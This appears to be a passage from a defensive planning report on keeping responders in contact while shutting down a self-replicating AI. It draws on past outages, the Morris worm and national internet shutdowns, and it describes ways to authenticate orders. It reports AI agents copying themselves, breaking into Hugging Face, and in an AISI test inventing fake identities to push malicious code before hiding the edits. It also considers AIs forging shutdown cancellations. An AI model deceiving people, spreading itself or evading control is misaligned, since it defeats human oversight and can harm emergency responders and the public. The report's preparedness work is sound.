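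The outage also cut off FirstNet, the national network for American emergency services, which AT&T runs under a government contract. FirstNet users lost service from 2:45 to 5:00am. Priority calling could not help a phone that was unable to register with the network. AT&T restored FirstNet users before its other customers, but sent its first notice at 5:53am, almost an hour after their service returned. A fire chief whose phone stopped working at 2:45 would have waited more than three hours to learn from AT&T whether the fault was in the phone or nationwide. In *FirstNet Authority Update on Network Outage Task Force*, Wassel concedes that the network fell short of public safety's standards. His task force recommended better outage alerts.

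Some channels kept working during the outage. Phones that connected to another carrier's masts could still make emergency calls. AT&T's 4G equipment could still broadcast government alerts, and it received six during the outage. Such alerts can warn the public, but people can't reply to them. AT&T encouraged customers to make calls over Wi-Fi, though some got an error message when they tried to turn the feature on.

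The Congressional Research Service's *AT&T Network Outage* lists electronic payments, parking meters and fire alarms among the services that depended on AT&T's network. A data centre manager with a backup phone might therefore still lose alarms or other equipment that they hadn't realised used the same carrier.

### Masts on batteries

Phone networks failed in the Iberian blackout because they lost power. The European grid operators' final report found that the blackout began in Spain and had several technical causes (summarised in the Portuguese government's *Blackout*, 2026). The failures compounded each other in under 90 seconds (Euronews, 2026), so nobody had time to warn the phone companies.

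When the grid collapsed at 11:33am Portuguese time, masts switched to batteries or generators. Portuguese masts have batteries that last two to eight hours, and the most important masts also have generators, according to INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*. Demand for mobile service surged as the batteries ran down, and carriers took drastic measures to save power. *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, an analysis by the mobile industry's trade body, GSMA, found that some Portuguese carriers held up much better than others, with a wider gap between them than in Spain. Service returned with the grid, from north to south, so Porto recovered before Lisbon.

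It is hard to say how many people lost service in the blackout. Anacom counted 14.6 million affected subscribers across all security incidents in 2025, largely because of the blackout, according to Lisboeta News' *Anacom reports a 6% increase in security incidents in 2025, reaching 87* (2026). That total exceeds Portugal's population because one person can have several subscriptions.

The blackout made it hard to reach the emergency number, 112, from landlines, but mobile users could still get through wherever at least one network was working, according to Anacom findings reported by the Portuguese news agency Lusa (2025). The power loss also disrupted communication among the emergency services, the authorities and civil protection staff. A government minister later acknowledged that there had been no action plan for serious crises, and the government created a national operations centre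 in November 2025. A parliamentary working group has since called for a review of the emergency services' own radio network, minimum backup power for communications at critical sites, and agreed procedures for refuelling generators (Lusa, 2026).

Ofcom's modelling, reported by ISPreview, suggests that about 20 per cent of British mobile masts can run for at least an hour without mains electricity. In a power cut of up to an hour, about two thirds of people could still make an emergency call, because emergency calls can use any available network. Fewer could call a colleague, because an ordinary call normally needs the caller's own carrier.

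Ofcom's early, rough estimate is that an hour of backup power on all four British mobile networks would cost between £0.9 billion and £1.8 billion. Some carriers have balked at the expense. ISPreview (2026) reports that Ofcom has clarified what it expects of them in new guidance. But a planner might still struggle to find out which sites would keep a signal in a power cut. In *Mobile Phones*, a written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026) said the British government did not hold information detailed enough to show what share of masts serving rural areas had backup power.

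If a shutdown cut the power, people would have limited time to make the phone calls needed to manage it. Masts with two-hour batteries would stop working halfway through the four-hour version of the call tree.

### A health service without email

During the 2021 cyberattack on Ireland's health service, the HSE, the public phone networks kept working, but HSE staff lost email and networked phones. Attackers had entered the HSE's systems in March, after an employee opened a malicious file attached to an email, and they began encrypting computers at about 1am on 14 May. The HSE responded by switching off all its IT systems and disconnecting the national health network from the internet, which shut the attackers out but also cut off the staff's email and phones.

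During the Conti cyber attack on Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), staff switched to mobile phones, fax, face-to-face meetings and the analogue phones they still had. The main difficulty was knowing whom to call. According to PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), hospitals and local health services had to draw up call trees and choose alternative channels during the first stage of the response, which took people away from other response work. Staff couldn't access some plans because nobody had printed them. About six people handled internal communications for all 130,000 staff. Some patients were told to come in unless they heard otherwise, and others to stay at home unless someone told them to come.

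Managers did have some advantages. The national crisis team met at 8:30 that morning, using a routine it had developed during the Covid-19 pandemic. The HSE had also made its public website less dependent on its own systems after earlier IT failures, so the communications team could still publish there. The next day, senior managers set up a crisis room in another organisation's offices.

The HSE recovered its main identity system, which checks who is logging in, within days. But a month after the attack, only about 47 per cent of its servers were usable again, even though the attackers had released a working decryption key after six days. PwC considers it highly likely that recovery would have taken considerably longer without the key.

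### How far the four cases carry over

An AI emergency would pose much the same practical difficulties. An engineer whose phone had no signal couldn't join a conference call, and nobody could use a contact list stored on a locked server. Delays would matter more because the AI could keep spreading. Rogers took almost four hours to notify the 911 companies. At the upper-limit growth rate from Palisade's simulation, the number of AI copies would increase about 22-fold in that time.

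The repair times are a less reliable guide, because an AI emergency could take longer to bring under control than any of these outages. Once Rogers had found the missing filter, nothing was working to undo the repair, and AT&T's faulty equipment stayed disconnected. A spreading AI might move to other machines or break into a repaired one again. Of the four cases, only Ireland's involved a human opponent, and even there the malware did not spread by itself, which PwC list among the reasons the damage was not worse.

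In three of the cases, people could also use another network that still worked. Rogers borrowed its rivals' SIM cards, some AT&T customers reached 911 through other carriers, and Irish health staff used public mobile networks. In the Iberian blackout, every carrier in the affected area lost mains power at the same time, and any remaining service depended on batteries and generators. The blackout is therefore the closest comparison for a government order to cut power across a region. The Rogers outage is a better guide to what would happen if one carrier failed while the others kept running.

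A spreading AI would not necessarily bring down the phones, since it needs network links to copy itself, but the people trying to stop it might do so by accident. Both the Rogers and AT&T outages began with planned changes to a working network, and the FCC later reminded carriers to prepare such changes carefully. Engineers rushing to block an AI would have to make unfamiliar changes on many networks at once, with little time to test them.

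## How cutting off an AI can also cut off the people fighting it

If a spreading AI travels over the internet, an obvious containment measure is to disconnect the machines it is using or might reach next. Engineers could do this for one company, for a country or, in theory, for the whole world. The objection to doing it on a large scale has four steps:

1. The AI uses the internet to copy itself and to coordinate its copies.
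2. Disconnection would therefore slow it down.
3. The people fighting the AI, and the services everyone else needs, use the same networks.
4. Disconnection would therefore slow the response too.

Even if all four steps are right, disconnection could still be worthwhile, for example if it delayed the responders by a few hours and the AI by a few weeks. Whether it is depends on how much each side loses and on whether the responders have another way to talk.

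### What an AI loses without a network

To install a model on another computer, as agents did in Palisade's tests, an agent has to move a large file. The model that copied itself in those tests had 27 billion parameters, which take up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. A fast connection of one gigabit per second would carry the file in about seven minutes, but without a connection the agent couldn't send it.

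Cutting internet connections would slow the AI's spread but might not stop it. Copies already installed would lose contact with each other and with new targets, but they could still damage whatever they had reached. An AI inside a large cloud company might also keep moving between that company's data centres, because some of these companies own private cables that don't depend on the public internet.

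### Who would have to cooperate in a global shutdown

The most detailed published assessment is RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), which considers a worldwide internet shutdown as one of three extreme responses to an AI that has spread across the globe and threatens humanity. It covers only actions that the United States might take alone and at short notice, and leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. Vermeer calls the analysis preliminary. It assumes that the AI spreads over the internet, as published scenarios describe, and does not test that assumption.

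The internet has no central control room, so a shutdown would need the cooperation of a great many organisations.

| Part of the internet | How many | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Separately run networks | About 200,000 | Companies, universities and governments, each with its own policies |
| Largest backbone companies | No published list | Private firms, most of them probably outside the United States |
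| Operators at the top of the internet's naming system | 12 | Nine in the United States, and one each in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan |
| Exchange points, where networks meet | More than 1,000 or 1,500, depending on the count | Operators in many countries |
| Undersea cables | More than 600, including planned ones | Owners in many countries |

Vermeer thinks it is physically impossible to disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to be useful. Disconnecting just the exchange points would take near-unanimous international agreement and thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and some traffic would still get through by satellite or over private links. He thinks a partial disconnection could seriously impede an AI's spread, but even that would be immensely hard to organise.

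Shutting down the internet to stop an AI would also cut off the industrial control systems, banks, public safety services, traffic control and armed forces that use it. Vermeer expects massive economic harm if nobody has prepared these services to run without the internet. Some losses might hurt people more than the AI. For example, the domain name system exists because people find names easier to use than numerical addresses, but a capable AI might be able to use the addresses directly.

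Vermeer points out that even after a successful shutdown, people would have to coordinate the removal of the remaining copies without the internet. He concludes that governments should plan joint responses before a crisis, because a country acting alone at the last minute would probably fail. His figures for networks and cables give good reason to doubt that a shutdown could be complete. His remarks about what a clever AI could work around are more speculative, since nobody has tested such an AI against a damaged internet.

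### The worm of November 1988

People have already fought a self-copying program while disconnecting from each other. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that broke into computers through flaws in common software. The internet then had just over 60,000 computers, and Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* reports that the worm reached thousands of them. It infected the same machines again and again until many were too overloaded to do other work, though it didn't destroy files.

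The Morris worm spread partly through the program that handled email. In *The Morris Worm*, Orman (2003) considers the resulting loss of email across large parts of the internet the worm's most disruptive effect. Responders were therefore losing their main communication channel before anyone chose to disconnect.

Six days later, more than 75 researchers and administrators met to compare what they had learned. The chronology below comes from the National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988). All times are US Eastern.

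| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 2 November, 17:00 | Cornell detects the worm |
| 23:28 | A researcher sends the first notice that several sites are under attack |
| Thursday 3 November, 03:34 | A researcher at Harvard posts a warning, which takes 26 hours to reach MIT |
| 04:00 | The worm has infected about 1,000 computers, and the overloaded network is slowing its spread |
| 04:48 | Lawrence Livermore, a government laboratory in California, disconnects |
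| 06:00 | The University of California at Berkeley posts a fix for the mail program |
| 10:00 | The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory disconnects |
| 11:30 | The Defense Communications Agency cuts the links between the military and research networks |
| Friday 4 November, 00:00 | Berkeley posts a fix for a second flaw |
| 11:00 | The agency reopens the links |
| 18:00 | The worm is mostly gone |

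According to the entries for early Thursday, congestion slowed the worm. It probably also helped delay a warning from Harvard, which took more than a day to reach MIT, in the same city.

Many sites reacted to the worm by switching off their email. Mark Eichin, who analysed the worm at MIT, found that it could still get in by other routes, and that switching off email kept people from hearing about those routes and the software needed to block them. Spafford also reports that disconnected sites hampered the spread of Berkeley's first fix. Some administrators got the information from Usenet, a network of public discussion groups, but others had switched that off too.

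Disconnected sites also found it harder to test a fix or study the worm. Livermore's staff installed a fix on one machine and reconnected the machine to test the fix, and the worm infected it again. The Army laboratory disconnected before it had a specimen to analyse. At 23:00 on Thursday, its researchers put a protected computer back on the network as a trap, but they didn't catch a specimen until 00:30 on Saturday.

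People turned to the telephone. Berkeley's researchers called Livermore to say they were working on a fix. The Army laboratory kept six four-line telephones busy throughout and called the Defense Communications Agency about every three hours. Livermore also handed employees a memo as they arrived at its three gates, and described the fixes to 300 people at a meeting.

Los Alamos, another government laboratory, had less success. Most of the information it received was inaccurate, partly because people without technical training had passed it on to each other. Its staff did not get the first fix until Thursday evening, and then struggled to find out who had written it and whether it was reliable.

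The worm was much easier to stop than a spreading AI would be. It couldn't change its methods, so a fix that worked at Berkeley would work on the same kind of machine anywhere else. The experts were also a small community, and many already knew whom to call. They got rid of the worm in about 48 hours despite having cut some of their own communications, but people fighting an AI probably couldn't count on the same advantages.

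### A telephone line for the next emergency

The first of the meeting's 11 recommendations was a coordination centre that administrators could contact at any hour. The second was an emergency broadcast network, a bank of telephone lines that would play recorded announcements about the state of the network and the available fixes. The participants had noticed that in November the fixes travelled over the same network as the worm. The National Computer Security Center warned that if that network had gone down, there would have been "no way to coordinate efforts and disseminate patches".

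They also asked for a response team that could assemble quickly, better training for system operators, and a way to check who had issued a fix. In December, the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988) endorsed a national centre with its own emergency communications and a procedure for recalling key staff.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was already setting up a prototype at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. This became the CERT Coordination Center, which collected reports of security problems and helped organisations respond to them. Ten years after the worm, a contributor to the security mailing list Bugtraq complained that CERT reacted far too slowly to help in a crisis. The contributor kept a paper list of phone and fax numbers instead, and feared an attack at a time when voice and data shared the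 same lines and might fail together.

Most phone calls now travel as data, so voice and data share lines in most places. Recorded phone announcements wouldn't reach anyone whose carrier had failed. But phone companies carry many calls over their own managed networks rather than the public internet, so a country could lose the internet and keep some or all of its phone service, depending on which equipment the engineers disconnected.

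### Egypt, 2011

Egypt lost almost all of its internet connections early on Friday 28 January 2011, a day when mass protests were planned. Scientific American reported that five large providers shut down their connections at 12:34am and that about 93 per cent of Egyptian networks were out of service. The providers were mostly private companies, but they needed state licences. According to Gizmodo's *How Egypt Turned Off the Internet*, Vodafone said that Egyptian law obliged it to comply with the government's order.

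Many reports described officials phoning Egypt's internet providers one at a time. This account seems to come from James Cowie of Renesys, which monitored internet traffic. He saw the providers go offline within minutes of each other and wrote that this "looks like people getting phone calls, one at a time", as quoted in Discover's *How Egypt Shut Down the Web*. He also hedged when he told the Los Angeles Times that "it seems" the companies got a call. The timing fits his explanation, and Vodafone confirmed that there was an order, but neither proves that officials gave it by phone.

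If Cowie was right, Egypt's government disconnected the country with a handful of calls. Very few companies connected Egypt to the outside world, and all of them had to obey the same regulator. A coordinator trying to disconnect the networks in Vermeer's table would have to call far more people and would have no authority over most of them.

The government also cut off its own offices, along with banks, schools and embassies, if they used one of the four biggest providers, according to the OpenNet Initiative's *Egypt's Internet Blackout*. Noor, a smaller provider whose customers included the stock exchange, stayed online.

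On 28 January, the Egyptian government ordered mobile carriers to suspend service in selected areas, and some coverage returned a day later, according to Capacity Media's *Egypt cuts internet in attempt to silence protests*. The internet restrictions lasted until 2 February, so for several days some Egyptians could make mobile calls while almost nobody could get online. But phones and the internet were easier to separate in 2011 than they are now.

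### Afghanistan, 2025

Afghanistan's Taliban authorities shut down the country's fibre-optic network at 5pm on 29 September 2025, which also cut off phone service. UNAMA's *Out of reach* (2025) reports that people across the country had no internet and could not make mobile calls or send texts for 48 hours. UNAMA, the United Nations mission in Afghanistan, interviewed 111 people in 32 of the 34 provinces.

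Minutes before the shutdown, an official told the news agency AFP that it would take down 8,000 to 9,000 telecommunications towers and that there was no other system to communicate with (The Express Tribune, 2025). The telecoms regulator and ministry ordered the shutdown, according to Afghanistan International's *Afghanistan Plunged Into Blackout After Nationwide Telecom, Internet Shutdown* (2025). Companies had time to warn some customers, but the government gave the public no notice.

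The shutdown disrupted the authorities' own work. A Lowy Institute commentary noted that the Taliban ran daily government affairs on apps such as WhatsApp. Police had to fall back on high-frequency radio and messengers on motorcycles. Officials could not process passport applications because the records were in a central computer system. At one border crossing, hundreds of lorries waited because customs officers needed the internet to record them. When a journalist asked several government departments for an explanation, staff knew only that the network was off. Rumours spread of a coup and of American troops landing at an airbase.

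The effects on emergency services were worse. People had to walk to police checkpoints to report emergencies, and one family could not call the fire brigade when their house caught fire. In Laghman province, a hospital's only available ambulance broke down while a pregnant woman was bleeding severely. Staff had to wait hours for someone to carry a message to the provincial centre, and her baby died. A doctor in another province said that five malnourished children died on the first night because the hospital there was short of staff and could not call in more doctors.

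These are witness accounts, and no one knows how many deaths the shutdown caused nationwide. But similar accounts came from many places, and the basic cause is not in doubt, because the phones were off everywhere.

When emergency calls stopped coming in, ambulance dispatchers had no way of knowing how many people needed help. A coordinator who had disconnected a region would face the same uncertainty about the AI. If no reports of new infections came in, the copies might be gone, or the people who had found them might have no way to report it.

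The hospital that sent messages by motorcycle found that delivery could take from hours to a full day. If the earlier call tree used motorcycles, with two hours per message and one messenger per sender, the last site would get the order after 60 hours instead of two and a half hours.

### Sparing voice and emergency services

One reply is that engineers could block ordinary internet traffic but leave phone calls, emergency services and a few essential organisations connected. The shutdowns in Egypt and Afghanistan offer some support for this. Egypt left one provider online and restored some mobile service while the internet was still off. Two weeks before Afghanistan's national shutdown, the authorities cut the fibre network in individual provinces, then reconnected government offices, banks, consulates and UN offices in some of them, according to UNAMA.

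Selective disconnection takes preparation, though. The Afghan authorities made their exceptions over several days, and when they disconnected the whole country later that month, they cut off the phones and the police too. To protect voice calls, a phone company would need to know beforehand which cables, servers and power supplies the calls depended on. It would also need to ensure that its engineers could still reach the equipment afterwards, which Rogers's engineers could not do during its 2022 outage.

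A list of essential organisations could also include one that the AI is already inside. If that hospital or ministry stayed online, the AI might use it to reach the others. Operators of individual plants can reduce this danger by disconnecting their control systems, but a ministry coordinating the response has to keep talking to outsiders.

Limiting the capacity of a connection might work better than choosing who gets one. At 10 kilobits per second, responders couldn't use video, but they could still exchange short written orders, because a standard text message would take only about a tenth of a second to send. Copying the 54-gigabyte model over the same link would take about 500 days, or four months if the AI compressed the file to a quarter of its size.

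Agents can also use short messages, which weakens this approach. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used a message board, and an agent can send commands to a distant computer without copying its model there. Slow links would therefore hinder agents' replication much more than their coordination. They also would not help services that need more data, such as the Afghan hospitals that normally sent X-rays elsewhere for specialists to read.

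### When to disconnect and when to reconnect

A simple model suggests that the best time to disconnect is early. Suppose that each copy of the AI makes *g* new copies an hour on average, and that responders remove copies at a rate of *r* per copy per hour. If there are *N*₀ copies at the start, the number after *t* hours is:

*N* = *N*₀ × e^((*g* − *r*)*t*)

Now suppose that disconnection cuts both rates by 90%, hurting both sides equally. The figures below are illustrative, although a *g* of 0.8 is close to the upper limit from Palisade's simulation.

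| Stage | *g* | *r* | Connected | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, when the AI is spreading faster than people can remove it | 0.8 | 0.2 | Copies increase by 82 per cent an hour | Copies increase by 6 per cent an hour |
| Later, when people are removing it faster than it spreads | 0.8 | 1.0 | Copies fall to 1 per cent in 23 hours | Copies fall to 1 per cent in 230 hours |

Early on, disconnection helps the responders even though it slows them as much as it slows the AI, because it gives them time to find a fix and organise. Once they have a fix and can remove copies quickly, the same disconnection delays the clean-up by more than eight days. The Defense Communications Agency did roughly this in 1988, when it cut the links between the two networks on Thursday morning and reopened them on Friday, after Berkeley had posted both fixes.

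The model leaves out, among other things, the risk that responders have missed a dormant copy, which is a reason to wait longer before reconnecting. Disconnection might also hurt the AI much more than the responders if the responders kept a working phone system, as the Irish health service's managers did when they shut down their computers in 2021. Without phones, responders would have to agree on the time or conditions for reconnecting before they disconnected, or send someone to each site with the order.

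## How responders could tell a real message from a false one

A technician who receives an order to disconnect a data centre, by phone or in person, has to decide whether it is real. A good connection doesn't prove that it is. A channel needs availability, secrecy and authenticity to protect against outages, eavesdropping and false messages respectively, and it can have one without the others.

A communication channel can become unavailable just when people need it. Hawaii's mobile networks were working on the morning of 13 January 2018, when the state's emergency agency mistakenly warned the public of a missile attack. The networks then became saturated and key officials couldn't reach each other, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*. A test call an hour earlier might have gone through. News of an AI shutdown could cause a similar surge in calls.

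### Listeners inside the phone companies

An intruder can also listen to calls on a line that is working normally. Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that American officials link to China, breached at least nine large US telecoms and broadband providers. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, reported that the group targeted the phones of leading politicians, including Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. US officials allege that it stole recordings of calls and many call records, according to CNA's *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*.

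Call records are useful to an attacker even without recordings of the calls. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warned that the stolen data could help Chinese intelligence services track their targets' communications and movements. In a shutdown, an AI with the same kind of records could work out who belonged to the call tree.

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, responded with *Mobile Communications Best Practice Guidance* (2024), which tells senior officials and politicians to assume that all their mobile communications are at risk of "interception or manipulation". It advises them to use only end-to-end encrypted services. These scramble each message on the sender's device, and only the recipient's device can unscramble it, so an intruder in the phone company's network can't read it. The guidance also advises against receiving login codes by ordinary text, because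 texts are not encrypted.

Planners can't assume that the carriers have since removed every intruder. CISA (2025) and its partners warned that Chinese state hackers were trying to keep long-term access to networks on several continents. Salt Typhoon's success shows that carriers can fail to notice an intruder while their service runs normally. It doesn't prove that an AI could do the same, because Salt Typhoon consists of skilled people.

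### Impostors on secure lines

Encryption keeps a conversation private but does not establish who is at the other end. In May 2025, the FBI warned that impostors were using texts and AI-generated voice messages to pose as senior US officials. Many of the people they contacted were current or former officials. The FBI's December update, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), dated the activity back to at least 2023 and noted that the impostors almost immediately asked victims to move to an encrypted app such as Signal.

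The FBI cautions that a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to the real one, so a technician shouldn't accept a shutdown order just because he recognises the caller's voice. The known aims of the impersonation campaign the FBI was warning about include money, personal documents and access to accounts. The campaign shows how convincing a fake can be, but it isn't evidence that anyone has forged a shutdown order.

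Intruders also join the meetings where people discuss how to remove them. The FBI's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory which the bureau and six other agencies updated in July 2025, warns that members of the criminal group of that name frequently join victims' incident calls, probably to learn how the security team is hunting them. Some pose as employees under invented names, backed by matching social media profiles. The danger would be greater on a call between a dozen companies, where few people would know each other's voices and an unfamiliar name would not stand out.

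An AI agent has used invented people too. *Incident Report* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes tests in which seven models made 122 attempts at hacking challenges. In ten of those attempts, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

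AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, and it can't say whether the agent thought the people were part of a fictional test. But nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. The case gives responders reason to be wary of apparent agreement. If three colleagues on a chat channel all support an order, a technician may take this as confirmation, but one agent could be running all three accounts.

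### Calling back

The simplest defence is to end the conversation and start a new one:

1. The technician writes down the order and the caller's name and post.
2. He hangs up and finds the caller's organisation on a printed list, ignoring any number the caller offered.
3. He rings that number and asks for the person by name or post.
4. He asks whether they gave the order, and they go through its contents together.

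The FBI gives similar advice to anyone who hears from a supposed official. The contact list for a shutdown has to be current, include deputies and be on paper, because an intruder could alter an electronic copy.

Calling back fails if the number has changed or the network is down. It also fails if an impostor controls the right number. The Scattered Spider advisory describes criminals who persuaded phone companies to transfer victims' numbers to them. CISA recommends setting a PIN on the phone account to make such transfers harder. A PIN would offer less protection against an intruder already inside the phone company.

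Confirmation also takes time. In the earlier call tree, where each call took five minutes, the last of 1,110 sites got the order after 150 minutes. If each site then spent five minutes calling back, and the caller waited for that call before trying the next site, the last site would have a confirmed order after 300 minutes. By then, at the upper-limit growth rate from Palisade's simulation, the AI would have made about 50 copies for each original one, compared with about seven after 150 minutes.

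### Challenge and response

People who share a secret can check each other during the original call. A fixed password is weak because anyone who overhears it can use it later. Challenge and response is safer because it requires a different answer each time. For example, the coordinator and the technician could hold identical printed cards with 100 numbered entries, each with four random letters.

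1. The coordinator rings and says that she has an order.
2. The technician picks an unused number, such as 37, and asks for that entry.
3. She reads out the four letters, and he compares them with his card.
4. She challenges him with a different number, so that she doesn't reveal the plan to a stranger.
5. Both cross out the two entries, and she gives the order.

Four letters have 456,976 combinations, so an impostor is very unlikely to guess the right one on the first try. An eavesdropper who hears the answer to number 37 learns nothing about the other entries. If the exchange adds one minute to each call, the tree takes 180 minutes, compared with 300 for calling back.

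The difficulty is distributing the cards. If any two of the 1,110 sites might need to check each other, every pair needs a different card, for a total of 1,110 × 1,109 ÷ 2 = 615,495 cards. Giving everyone the same card is much easier, but a thief with one copy could pose as anybody. In a fixed call tree, each site shares a card only with its caller and each site it calls, so 1,110 different cards are enough. But if a site's usual caller is unreachable, nobody else can give it an order that passes the check.

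The method fails if someone steals or photographs a card, or if an impostor relays the questions and answers between two honest people and then replaces the real order with a different one. People can also improvise a challenge. A Ferrari executive stopped a voice-cloning attempt by asking the caller a question, according to ITPro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones*. An improvised question takes no preparation, but an AI that had read the executive's email might have known the answer.

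### Signed messages

With a digital signature, any number of sites can check the same order. The coordinator holds a private key, a secret number stored on a secure device. Every site holds the matching public key, which doesn't need to be secret.

1. The coordinator writes the order and includes a serial number, the time and an expiry time.
2. Her device uses the private key to compute a signature from that exact text.
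3. She sends the order and signature over any channel that works.
4. Each site's device checks them against the public key. If anyone has changed a single character, the check fails.

Responders don't have to trust the people who carry a signed order, because they can detect any change to it. A stranger could deliver it on a memory stick. A common type of signature is 64 bytes long, which leaves room for a short order in a standard text message, but somebody reading the signature over the phone would have to dictate about 128 characters. The signature doesn't hide the order, so the coordinator would have to encrypt a secret order separately.

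Emergency alerts in the United States already rely on signatures. After Hawaii's false alert, the FCC required broadcasters and others who relay alerts to configure their equipment to reject any alert with an invalid signature or an expiry time outside the permitted limits, according to NPSTC's *FCC Seeks to Improve Reliability of Emergency Alerts*. To verify a shutdown message, each site would need the right public key, a device with an accurate clock, and staff who knew how to use the device. If the device were on the compromised network, an intruder might make it approve a forged message.

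An intruder who steals the private key can sign any message. Members of the hacking group Scattered Spider already search victims' networks for code-signing certificates, which companies use to vouch for their software. Responders also can't tell from a signature whether the person who signed an order was mistaken.

### Approval by two people

Organisations can require a second person to approve the order, in case the coordinator is mistaken or deceived. Each of them needs the authority to approve it, a deputy to stand in for them, and their own access to the evidence. If a false report has a 10 per cent chance of deceiving each person, it has only a 1 per cent chance of deceiving both when they judge independently. The chance stays at 10 per cent if the second person simply trusts the first.

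The rule also makes it harder to issue a genuine order. If each person is reachable 90 per cent of the time, both are reachable only 81 per cent of the time. Naming three people and requiring any two would raise that to about 97 per cent, and a false report would deceive at least two of them about 3 per cent of the time.

Mitchell (2026) reported in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* that, after the AISI incident, security specialists warned against approval processes that depend on one person's judgement. A second approval helps only if it comes from a second human. Requiring approvals from two online accounts would not have stopped an agent that could create as many accounts as it liked, so each approver has to pass a check such as a call-back or a challenge.

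### Cancelling a false order: Hawaii, 2018

On the morning of its false alert, Hawaii's emergency agency did not require a second approval to send an alert. A supervisor had started a missile drill with a recording that included both "exercise" and "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". The employee responsible for sending alerts thought the attack was real. The next shift's supervisor had misunderstood the plan and was not in the room.

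McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told senators on behalf of the FCC that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the false alert, because nobody else shared the mistake of the employee who sent it. The four national mobile carriers sent the alert out within seconds, and the alert systems give carriers no discretion to question a message. Checking the sender's identity would not have caught the error, because the employee was authorised to send alerts.

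Retracting the alert took much longer. The agency posted its first official denial on social media after 13 minutes, and the correction went out over the alert systems after 38 minutes, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* (2018). The drill checklist had no procedure for correcting a false alert. McGinnis said agencies should write one and send corrections over the same systems as the original alert.

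A shutdown plan would need to authenticate cancellations as strongly as the orders themselves. Nobody forged denials during Hawaii's false missile alert, but an AI would have good reason to forge a cancellation. Sites that believed it would switch their machines back on, so a social media post would not be enough. The coordinator could number each order and quote that number in a signed cancellation approved by a second person. A site that received the cancellation first could keep it and disregard the matching order when it arrived.

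Like an order to reconnect, the cancellation also needs a channel that the shutdown leaves working, such as a radio.

### When to obey a doubtful order

Sometimes a technician can't complete any of these checks and has to obey a doubtful order or ignore it. Let *p* be the probability that the order is genuine, and *C* the loss from obeying a false order. Let *L* be the loss from ignoring a genuine order, minus the loss the shutdown itself would have caused.

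If he obeys, he makes a mistake only when the order is false, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. If he ignores it, he makes a mistake only when it is genuine, so the expected loss is *pL*. He should obey if ignoring the order is worse on average:

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*C* + *L*) > *C*, and therefore:

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

| Loss from ignoring a genuine order | Obey if *p* is above |
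|---|---|
| *L* = *C* | 0.5 |
| *L* = 9*C* | 0.1 |
| *L* = 99*C* | 0.01 |
| *L* = 999,999*C* | 0.000001 |

If ignoring a genuine order does nine times as much harm as obeying a false one, the technician should obey any order with more than a 10 per cent chance of being real, even if it is probably fake. If sites obeyed orders that each had exactly a 10 per cent chance of being real, they would carry out about nine false shutdowns for each genuine one.

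Even an imperfect check can make the chance that an order is genuine high enough to justify obeying it. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 such orders are genuine, and that a check passes 95 per cent of genuine orders and 10 per cent of false ones. Before the check, an order has a 5 per cent chance of being genuine, which is too low to justify obeying it if *L* = 9*C*. About 48 genuine orders and 95 false ones pass the check, so an order that passes has about a one in three chance of being genuine, and the technician should obey it.

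If a reliable but slow check is available, he can also check before obeying. Let *D* be the extra damage that the delay would cause if the order were genuine. Checking first then does *pD* of harm on average, and obeying at once does (1 − *p*)*C*, so he should check first if *p* is below *C*/(*C* + *D*). If *D* is a ninth of *C*, the threshold is 0.9, and he should obey without checking only if he is more than 90 per cent sure the order is genuine.

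People would struggle to put numbers on *C*. Switching off spare servers might do very little harm, while switching off a hospital's computers could kill someone. The harm also depends on how many other sites obey the same forged order, because a hospital can divert patients to a neighbour only if the neighbour is still working. *C* should also include lost trust, because a false order makes people less willing to obey the next one. McGinnis warned that false alerts can shake the public's trust and endanger people in a real emergency.

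*L* is harder still, because nobody has experience of a spreading AI that people couldn't stop. One site's refusal might make no difference if hundreds of others also refuse, or it might leave the one copy from which the AI spreads again. The technician may not know whether the AI is at his site at all. If he imagines a large enough catastrophe, the threshold falls so close to zero that under the formula he should obey even an obvious hoax.

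If an AI knew that sites obeyed any order with at least a 10 per cent chance of being real, it could disrupt them by sending mediocre forgeries. The technician's estimate of *p* should then fall, because more of the orders he receives would be false. Good authentication makes the choice easier by moving *p* close to 0 or 1, where the exact values of *C* and *L* matter much less.

### Whether a capable AI would defeat all of this

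A sceptic could argue that these defences would rarely matter, because they would help only against an AI capable enough to interfere with communications but not capable enough to defeat every channel.

The first half of the argument does not account for people. Criminals and pranksters could forge messages during an emergency even if the AI could not, and Hawaii's false alert involved no adversary. Responders would therefore want call-backs and second approvals even if the AI were weak.

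The range in between may also be wide, and some current agents seem to be in it. The agent in AISI's tests could invent several people and put pressure on a stranger, but one careful maintainer stopped it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face obtained credentials for its internal messaging platform, but staff still ended the attack. However, AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The jump between two Claude models in Palisade's self-copying tests suggests that agents may pass through the range quickly.

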